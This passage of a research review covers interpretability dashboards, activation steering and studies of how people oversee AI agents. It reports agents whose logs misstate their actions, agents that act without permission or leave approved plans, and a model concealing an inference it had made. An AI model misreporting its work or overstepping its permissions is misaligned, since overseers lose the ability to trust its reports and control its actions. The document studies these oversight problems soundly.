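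In *AxBench*, the linear probe was among the best methods at detection and nearly the worst at steering. That steering result looks much worse than the 80% to 93% for TalkTuner's reading probes, but the answers were judged differently. TalkTuner's judge had to tell two answers apart, while the judge in *AxBench* also marked down answers that rambled or ignored the instruction.

Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. A slider for steering strength therefore also lets users make the answer worse, and they may not realize when they are doing so.

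Prompting led by more on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07, compared with 0.71 on the smaller one. This suggests that steering has less to offer as models improve, though two models from one family can't establish a trend. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly disputes the results for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations into many features for researchers to label. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering worked almost as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model with less compute. However, LoRA was itself well behind prompting in the original comparison, with a score of 0.615.

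*AxBench* tested tasks such as making a model mention a bridge, which differs from correcting its idea of who is asking. A language model also wrote the prompts, and ordinary users might write worse ones. Still, given the results, anyone proposing buttons that change the activations should have to show that they work better than a written request. There is little reason to expect this when a user can say what she wants in a few words, as the manager can with "by number of orders". The case for steering is stronger when she can't find the words or the model keeps ignoring them.

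### Later displays for ordinary users

Few similar tools followed *TalkTuner* outside research laboratories at first. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still described this kind of dashboard as a recent idea that might help users spot errors. Two studies have since tested similar displays on larger groups, but both displays show the chatbot's own traits rather than how it represents the user.

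The first, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), comes close to the comparison missing from the 2024 study. In it, 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot, and all of them could then chat with it for ten minutes and revise the instructions. Before chatting, 42 of them also saw a circular chart that predicted traits such as empathy and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree) from the model's activations as it read their instructions.

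People liked the chart. They rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But it had no measurable effect on what they did:

| | With the chart | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the instructions written | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| "Did you arrive at your desired character?" (out of 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 |
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards (out of 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant, and the evidence for it is weak because the groups did not differ significantly in how much trust rose during the session. The finished chatbots had similar traits in both groups.

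The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since almost everyone was happy with their chatbot. The chart was also less reliable for some traits than others. In the researchers' checks, the score for making things up explained only 34% of the variation it was supposed to track, compared with 73% to 90% for traits such as empathy and formality. One participant explicitly asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot wasn't giving it priority, and then received false information. The chart had revealed a problem, but the participant had no control to try other than the request they had already made.

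The second study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), did find that people learned something. In it, 246 people rated six traits of a chatbot before and after talking to it. Some saw no chart, some saw a fixed chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and others saw a chart that changed after every message, with a history of each trait and a notice naming the trait that had shifted most. Both charts brought people's ratings closer to the scores calculated from the activations, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the changing chart did better than the fixed one by a similar amount. The charts also reduced people's overconfidence in their predictions.

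Karny and colleagues graded people against the same kind of score that the charts displayed, so someone who remembered the chart would do well whether or not it described the chatbot correctly. The researchers had checked the scores beforehand by having a language model write instructions calling for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. Those levels explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores, which is reasonable evidence that the scores were faithful. However, participants could not adjust the traits on the screen, so the experiment did not test steering.

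*PatchLens* (2026) lets non-experts experiment on a model in their browser. One of its tools, activation patching, replaces some of the model's activations and shows how this affects the output. In a study with 61 people, the researchers detected no difference between what users learned from PatchLens and what they learned from a tool that explains how such models are built.

### What a model won't say about the user

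Chen and colleagues also tried the simpler method of asking LLaMa2Chat directly. When they asked about the user's gender, it refused to guess in 88% of conversations, responding that it couldn't make assumptions. Its stated answers were right 10% of the time. When the researchers started its reply with "I think the gender of this user is", accuracy rose to 86%. The reading probe, which uses the model's activations, reached 94%.

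In one example, the model's middle layers represented the user's gender correctly, but the last two layers replaced it. A user who relied on the model's answer would have concluded that it had not inferred her gender, even though that inference could still affect its advice.

The best argument for internal readouts is that a probe, unlike a restatement or a reasoning text, doesn't depend on the model to report its interpretation accurately. It can also give a reading before the model starts its reply, which is early enough to prevent a bad answer.

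However, TalkTuner's users could see only four attributes, which the researchers had chosen and divided into a few categories each. The researchers had originally included non-binary gender but removed it because both the generated conversations and the probes confused it with sexual orientation. If the chatbot had shortened the trip to the Maldives because it inferred that the user was a nervous traveller, all four readings could have been correct without explaining why the trip was shorter.

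### Reading the words a model could say

A method published in July 2026 avoids choosing the labels in advance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use the model's own vocabulary as the list of labels. Their *Jacobian lens* works like this:

1. Run the model on 1,000 ordinary texts and calculate how a tiny change in one layer's activations would change the final layer, at that token and at later ones.
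2. Average the results. This gives one table of numbers, *J*, for each layer.
3. Multiply any activation from that layer by *J*, then apply the step that normally turns the final layer into word probabilities.

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Because of the averaging, a word can rank highly even if the model never says it in the current conversation.

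In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" appeared high on the list. They swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", without changing the rest of the activations, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

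They then split the model's full representation of a concept into a part built from these word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping it moved the new word into the top five 59% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so only 5% of the time. This is another reason a direction that works well for reading a representation can work poorly for controlling it. A probe trained on the whole list of activations may well rely on the remainder, which seems to have little influence on what the model reports.

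The ranked list has two limits as a display. The basic method covers only concepts that fit into a single token, so "revenue" might appear on the manager's screen but "net of refunds" would not. More seriously, the model can use a concept that isn't on the list. When the researchers had the model continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" appeared on the list only when they asked which part of speech would come next. Anthropic, whose models the study used, also notes that fluent speech and the recall of simple facts don't depend on these representations.

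A model might choose `SUM` just as automatically. The manager would then see nothing about revenue and could conclude that the model had made no assumption. No study has yet tested how ordinary users read such a list.

### Privacy

Seven of TalkTuner's 19 users worried about privacy, and some mentioned targeted advertising. Five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them. One user pointed out that a person with little money might dislike having to set their own status to "low" to get suitable advice.

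The model makes guesses about users whether or not they can see the dashboard. One participant valued the dashboard because without it nobody would know how much the chatbot had inferred. But the dashboard turns a pattern in thousands of numbers into a labelled profile, which a company could store or sell much more easily. Users make that profile more accurate when they correct a wrong guess.

The risk grows as the display draws on more of the user's history. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes Latent Mirror, a hypothetical extension of TalkTuner that nobody has tested. People could ask what a model has inferred about their habits and decisions from months or years of conversations, and suppress assumptions they disagree with. To answer, the system would have to search those conversations, including things the user may have forgotten telling it.

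## Reviewing the plans and actions of AI agents

An agent uses its interpretation of a request to act as well as to answer. Suppose the manager types "Send our best customers last quarter a thank-you present" to an agent that can use the order database, a gift shop's website and her email. The agent still has to decide who the best customers are, and it must also decide how much to spend, which address to use and whether to sign a card in her name. Some of these choices may come up only at the shop's checkout. Harlow Marine's hamper may already have shipped by the time she checks what the agent chose.

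### Why agents are harder to check

If an agent writes its plan before opening a shop's website, the plan can't show a choice the agent makes at the checkout, so even an accurate plan covers only part of how the agent interpreted the request. Agents also depart from their plans, and their logs can be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use three agents. The most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the action it took. In a travel task, the log read "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

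Wrong choices are hard to spot because the record of an agent's actions is long. According to Zhou and colleagues, agent tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes. The manager would have to find one wrong choice among dozens of mostly routine entries.

To correct an agent's error, a user has to know where it started, since later steps may depend on it. For *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave eight people an early version of an agent that let them edit single steps. Five hesitated to make edits because they couldn't predict how the later steps would be affected.

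Finally, a correction has no effect on an action that the agent can't undo, such as sending an email. The manager can rerun a database query as often as she likes, so she has until she uses the list to notice a mistake, but she has to notice an agent's mistake before it places the order.

### Four ways to step in

*Plan preview* lets the user read and change the plan before work starts. The research features of ChatGPT and Gemini offer this, according to their developers' documentation. Changing the plan at this stage takes little effort because there is no work to redo, but the agent has not yet found out most of what it will need to know.

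*Step confirmation* makes the agent stop for approval before particular actions. Coding agents often do this through permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes requests to run a command, change a file or use an outside resource. Such a request shows the action but not necessarily the interpretation behind it. "Order two hampers for $160?" may be well within the manager's budget, but the hampers may still go to the wrong customers. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

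*Pause and takeover* lets the user interrupt at any time. ChatGPT's agent offered this in 2025, but six of the eight people Zhou and colleagues observed said it left them unsure when to check on the agent. They had to keep watching, which defeats much of the purpose of handing over the task.

*Branching* keeps the original steps and starts a new sequence from an edited step, so that the user can compare the two. This works for spreadsheets and code, but not for an action such as buying a hamper, because editing the step doesn't undo the purchase.

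Zhou and colleagues tried nine agents in 2025, which mainly operated websites and desktops, and found that few offered confirmation at well-chosen moments. Most ran the whole task and then showed the result. Some paused, but only when they couldn't continue, for instance because they needed a password. These agents may have changed since. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents with permission systems and found, according to Salerno and colleagues, that users often had to choose between approving actions by hand, which is tiresome, and leaving approval to a language model.

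### Six tasks with editable plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan preview and step confirmation together. For each of six everyday tasks, an agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248. Most of those excluded had failed attention checks.

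Participants were in one of four groups. The first accepted whatever the agent did. The second could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan. The third could check each action and approve it, comment on it or replace it. The fourth could both edit the plan and check the actions. He et al. rated the plans from 1 to 5, and three of the six started out perfect.

| Task | Agent's plan | Plan after editing | Right result, no involvement | Plan editing only | Action checks only | Both |
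|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

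Each person also said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues called this trust calibrated if the person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Calibration averaged 0.50 or 0.51 in every group.

Three of the six plans were perfect, so someone who trusted every plan would also score 0.50. Participants in the group with no involvement came close to doing that, trusting 87% of the perfect plans and 86% of the flawed ones. In the terms used for the vehicle experiments, their hit rate was high but their correct rejection rate was only 14%.

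The calibration score exaggerates some of their mistakes. The credit card plan counted as flawed, yet the agent got the right result from it 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. Conversely, anyone who trusted the plan for the trip to Japan counted as calibrated, although the agent working alone nearly always got that task wrong. Plan quality and outcomes were related, but even perfect plans led to a wrong result in 235 of 717 cases. In nearly half of those, the agent filled in a wrong detail, and in nearly half it failed to produce a valid action.

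Plan editing clearly helped only with the currency trades. That plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a trade. Because the plan listed both trades, even participants who knew exactly which trades to make could spot the problem only if they remembered from the tutorial how the agent would process a step. Most evidently didn't, since even the groups that could edit the plan got the right result only 10% to 13% of the time.

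When the plan was already perfect, edits could only make it worse. Success fell most on the alarm task, from 95% to 75%, when people edited the plan but didn't check the actions. The break-even calculation included this kind of harm, in which users spoil correct interpretations, and here it roughly cancelled the benefit of the repairs. None of the differences between the four average success rates was statistically clear.

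Confirming the agent's actions step by step clearly improved the result on only one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that conflicted with the request, which nobody could have seen in the plan. Checking actions raised success from 6% to 23%, or from 5% to 22% if only an exact match with the reference actions counts. More than three quarters of the people who could have rejected the itinerary still ended up with a wrong one.

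Taking part in planning also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions took more effort. People were less confident about whichever stage they took part in, so the controls didn't give them a false sense of mastery. The controls also didn't make them better judges of the plan. One participant who found the planning hard mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

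He and colleagues didn't let participants return to the plan once execution had begun, so anyone who discovered the missing currency trade then couldn't add a step for it. The participant who had left the plans alone suggested going back and forth between planning and testing, which is roughly what branching allows.

### More problems found, but similar spreadsheets

Sabouri and colleagues built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that combines all of these controls except takeover. It first lists the requirements it has inferred, which the user can change. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that later steps depend on. At each pause it shows the formula, the cells involved and an explanation. If the user's edit affects later steps, PISTA starts a new branch and keeps the old one.

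For the manager's list, this could mean seeing one `SUM` formula instead of a column of totals. Sabouri and colleagues chose to show formulas because their early testers had found it impractical to click through all the changed cells, and a single formula explains hundreds of them.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one financial task with PISTA and another with the same agent stripped of these features:

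| Average per session | PISTA | Stripped-down agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points in participants' explanations of what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

PISTA's users understood more of what the agent had done, and twelve of the sixteen felt more ownership of the result. They also seem to have found more problems, though Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for that difference, and the count includes issues the tool flagged. But the spreadsheets met about the same share of the requirements.

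One explanation is that people found errors but couldn't correct them. Sabouri and colleagues suspect that users still struggle to word a correction after a step-by-step display has shown them where the problem is. This would be a failure of the third condition, which detecting more errors wouldn't fix. Alternatively, the additional issues may have been minor or unrelated to the five requirements that determined the score. Trust may also have contributed, as one participant trusted PISTA more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

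The shorter prompts are convenient, but they aren't evidence of better corrections. A user who edits one step doesn't have to repeat the rest of the request, so the design almost guarantees shorter prompts.

With sixteen participants, the study is too small to establish that the outcomes were equal. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.40. If each person's two scores were unrelated, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 24 percentage points worse with PISTA to 30 points better, which is compatible with either a large benefit or a large loss. A useful follow-up would record whether users tried to correct each error they detected and whether the correction worked.

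### When to interrupt

PISTA stops at certain kinds of steps, regardless of how likely an error is. Zhou and colleagues instead calculate when a stop saves time. They found that people who discover an error at the end usually confirm that something is wrong, look through the history from the start to find the first bad step, tell the agent how to correct it, and then wait while it redoes everything from that step.

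An earlier check costs some time but can prevent a lot of rework. Suppose an agent needs *N* steps of *t* seconds each and gets each step right with probability *p*. One extra check after step *k* then saves, on average,

`(1 − p^k) × (N − k) × t`

because an error in the first *k* steps no longer forces the agent to repeat the other *N* − *k*. Take ten steps of 20 seconds with a check after the fifth. If *p* is 0.90, the expected saving is 0.41 × 100, or 41 seconds, so a check that takes 15 seconds is worthwhile. If *p* is 0.99, the saving is only 5 seconds and the check wastes time.

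This simplifies the full model, which also includes the time spent searching for the error and allows a different probability and duration for each step. The full model works backwards from the last step to find the best set of checkpoints.

In the test, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. They checked its work either only at the end or also at points the model had chosen. The extra checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

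The time saved depended on where the error was. With the extra checks, people finished about 29% faster when the error came early, and there was almost no difference when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they took 4.5% longer, as the formula would suggest, because they had confirmed correct work and still had to deal with the error afterwards.

These figures overstate the benefit of confirmation for reliable agents. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and Zhou and colleagues set the accuracy of each step between 87.5% and 93%, which gives the agent about a one-in-three chance of finishing without a mistake. Confirmation would save much less time if the agent usually succeeded.

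The model also assumes that whoever checks a step judges it correctly, and it treats everything before an approved step as settled. If the manager approves "top customers identified" without noticing the wrong measure, a later search for the error would start after the step that caused it. Even in the small observation study, where people knew they were supposed to check, they failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials.

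Time is also the wrong measure for actions that can't be undone. Suppose the agent with 99% accuracy orders the presents in step 6, and the manager has to spend an hour apologizing if the order is wrong. A check just before the order would save her another 0.049 × 3,600 seconds, or nearly three minutes, on average. If she caught only half of the errors, it would still save almost a minute and a half. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

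### When people check and when they don't

In 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Practitioners checked an AI agent's work more closely when the task was important and less closely when they trusted the agent or were short of time. They worked out what agents were doing mainly from what they could see, such as changed files, logs and reasoning texts, and were unsure about the rest. They were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access than access to sensitive data or permission to delete things.

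Users can judge how important a task is more easily than how likely the agent is to have misunderstood it. Participants in the confirmation test regarded shopping as trivial and expected few checks, even though the shopping agent had the lowest accuracy per step.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a coding agent's errors aren't obvious. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the supplied checks fail in two, and passed the checks but violated a written requirement in the other two. Participants could read the requirements at any time, and the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

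Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had done some checking:

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Went beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
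| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

They fixed two more by other means. The largest drop is from the number of cases where people checked anything to the number where they checked something relevant. In 23 cases, people only reran the example they had been given, asked the agent to "check" its work, or did something similarly general.

In one task, which would have been familiar to the manager, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants had to wonder about refunds to think of that test. Even so, they fixed 75% of the defects in this task, compared with 8% in the hardest one, so the overall rate depends as much on which defects were chosen as on the participants.

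People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, and they spent a larger share of that time not typing. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The manager knows what she meant by "best", but she may know little about the work the agent does after interpreting it.

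User complaints point to failures that this kind of checking can miss. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and identified 6,623 accounts of agents behaving in ways their users hadn't expected. In 11.5% of these, the agent departed from the expected or approved course of action. In another 10.3%, it misreported what it had done, which would mislead anyone relying on the log. The agent acted without permission in 4.2% and asked for permission needlessly in 1.2%.

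Those percentages measure what people post about, not how often it happens. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the resulting ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit. The users rated the most severe kinds of failure as the hardest to notice, which is a problem for any design that relies on people stepping in when something seems wrong.

### Keeping people in the loop

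Dissanayake and colleagues trace the argument that better automation makes people worse supervisors to Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in. Agents could make the problem worse because they do more of the work and more often do it well. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed at first checked an AI system's work, but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job.

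Their experiment offers some support. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to put them at ease, but the second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

But the decline isn't inevitable. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had actually performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants recognised more of the defects in the second half, though they didn't check more often. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

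Designs meant to keep people involved have had modest results so far. Users rescued some trips to Japan by checking the agent's actions, and well-timed confirmations saved half a minute per task, though nearly all of those tasks contained an error. Neither plan editing nor PISTA clearly improved overall results. The most discouraging evidence comes from an experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They approved each action, left the review to a model, or wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

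That makes it risky to treat an approval as proof that the user agreed with an interpretation. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a system shouldn't learn preferences from them. They also want users to be able to reject an entire approach, not just a single action. Otherwise, if the manager declines a hamper for Harlow Marine, the agent might offer the company a bottle of wine instead.

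Dissanayake and colleagues suggest helping users see what a check leaves out, such as requirements that no test has covered. Before ordering the presents, the agent could show the manager the two names, the measure it used and a note that it hadn't looked at refunds. She might not have thought to ask about refunds if the agent had only asked her to approve the order. Their experiment didn't test such a display, which would work only if the agent could recognise that refunds might matter.
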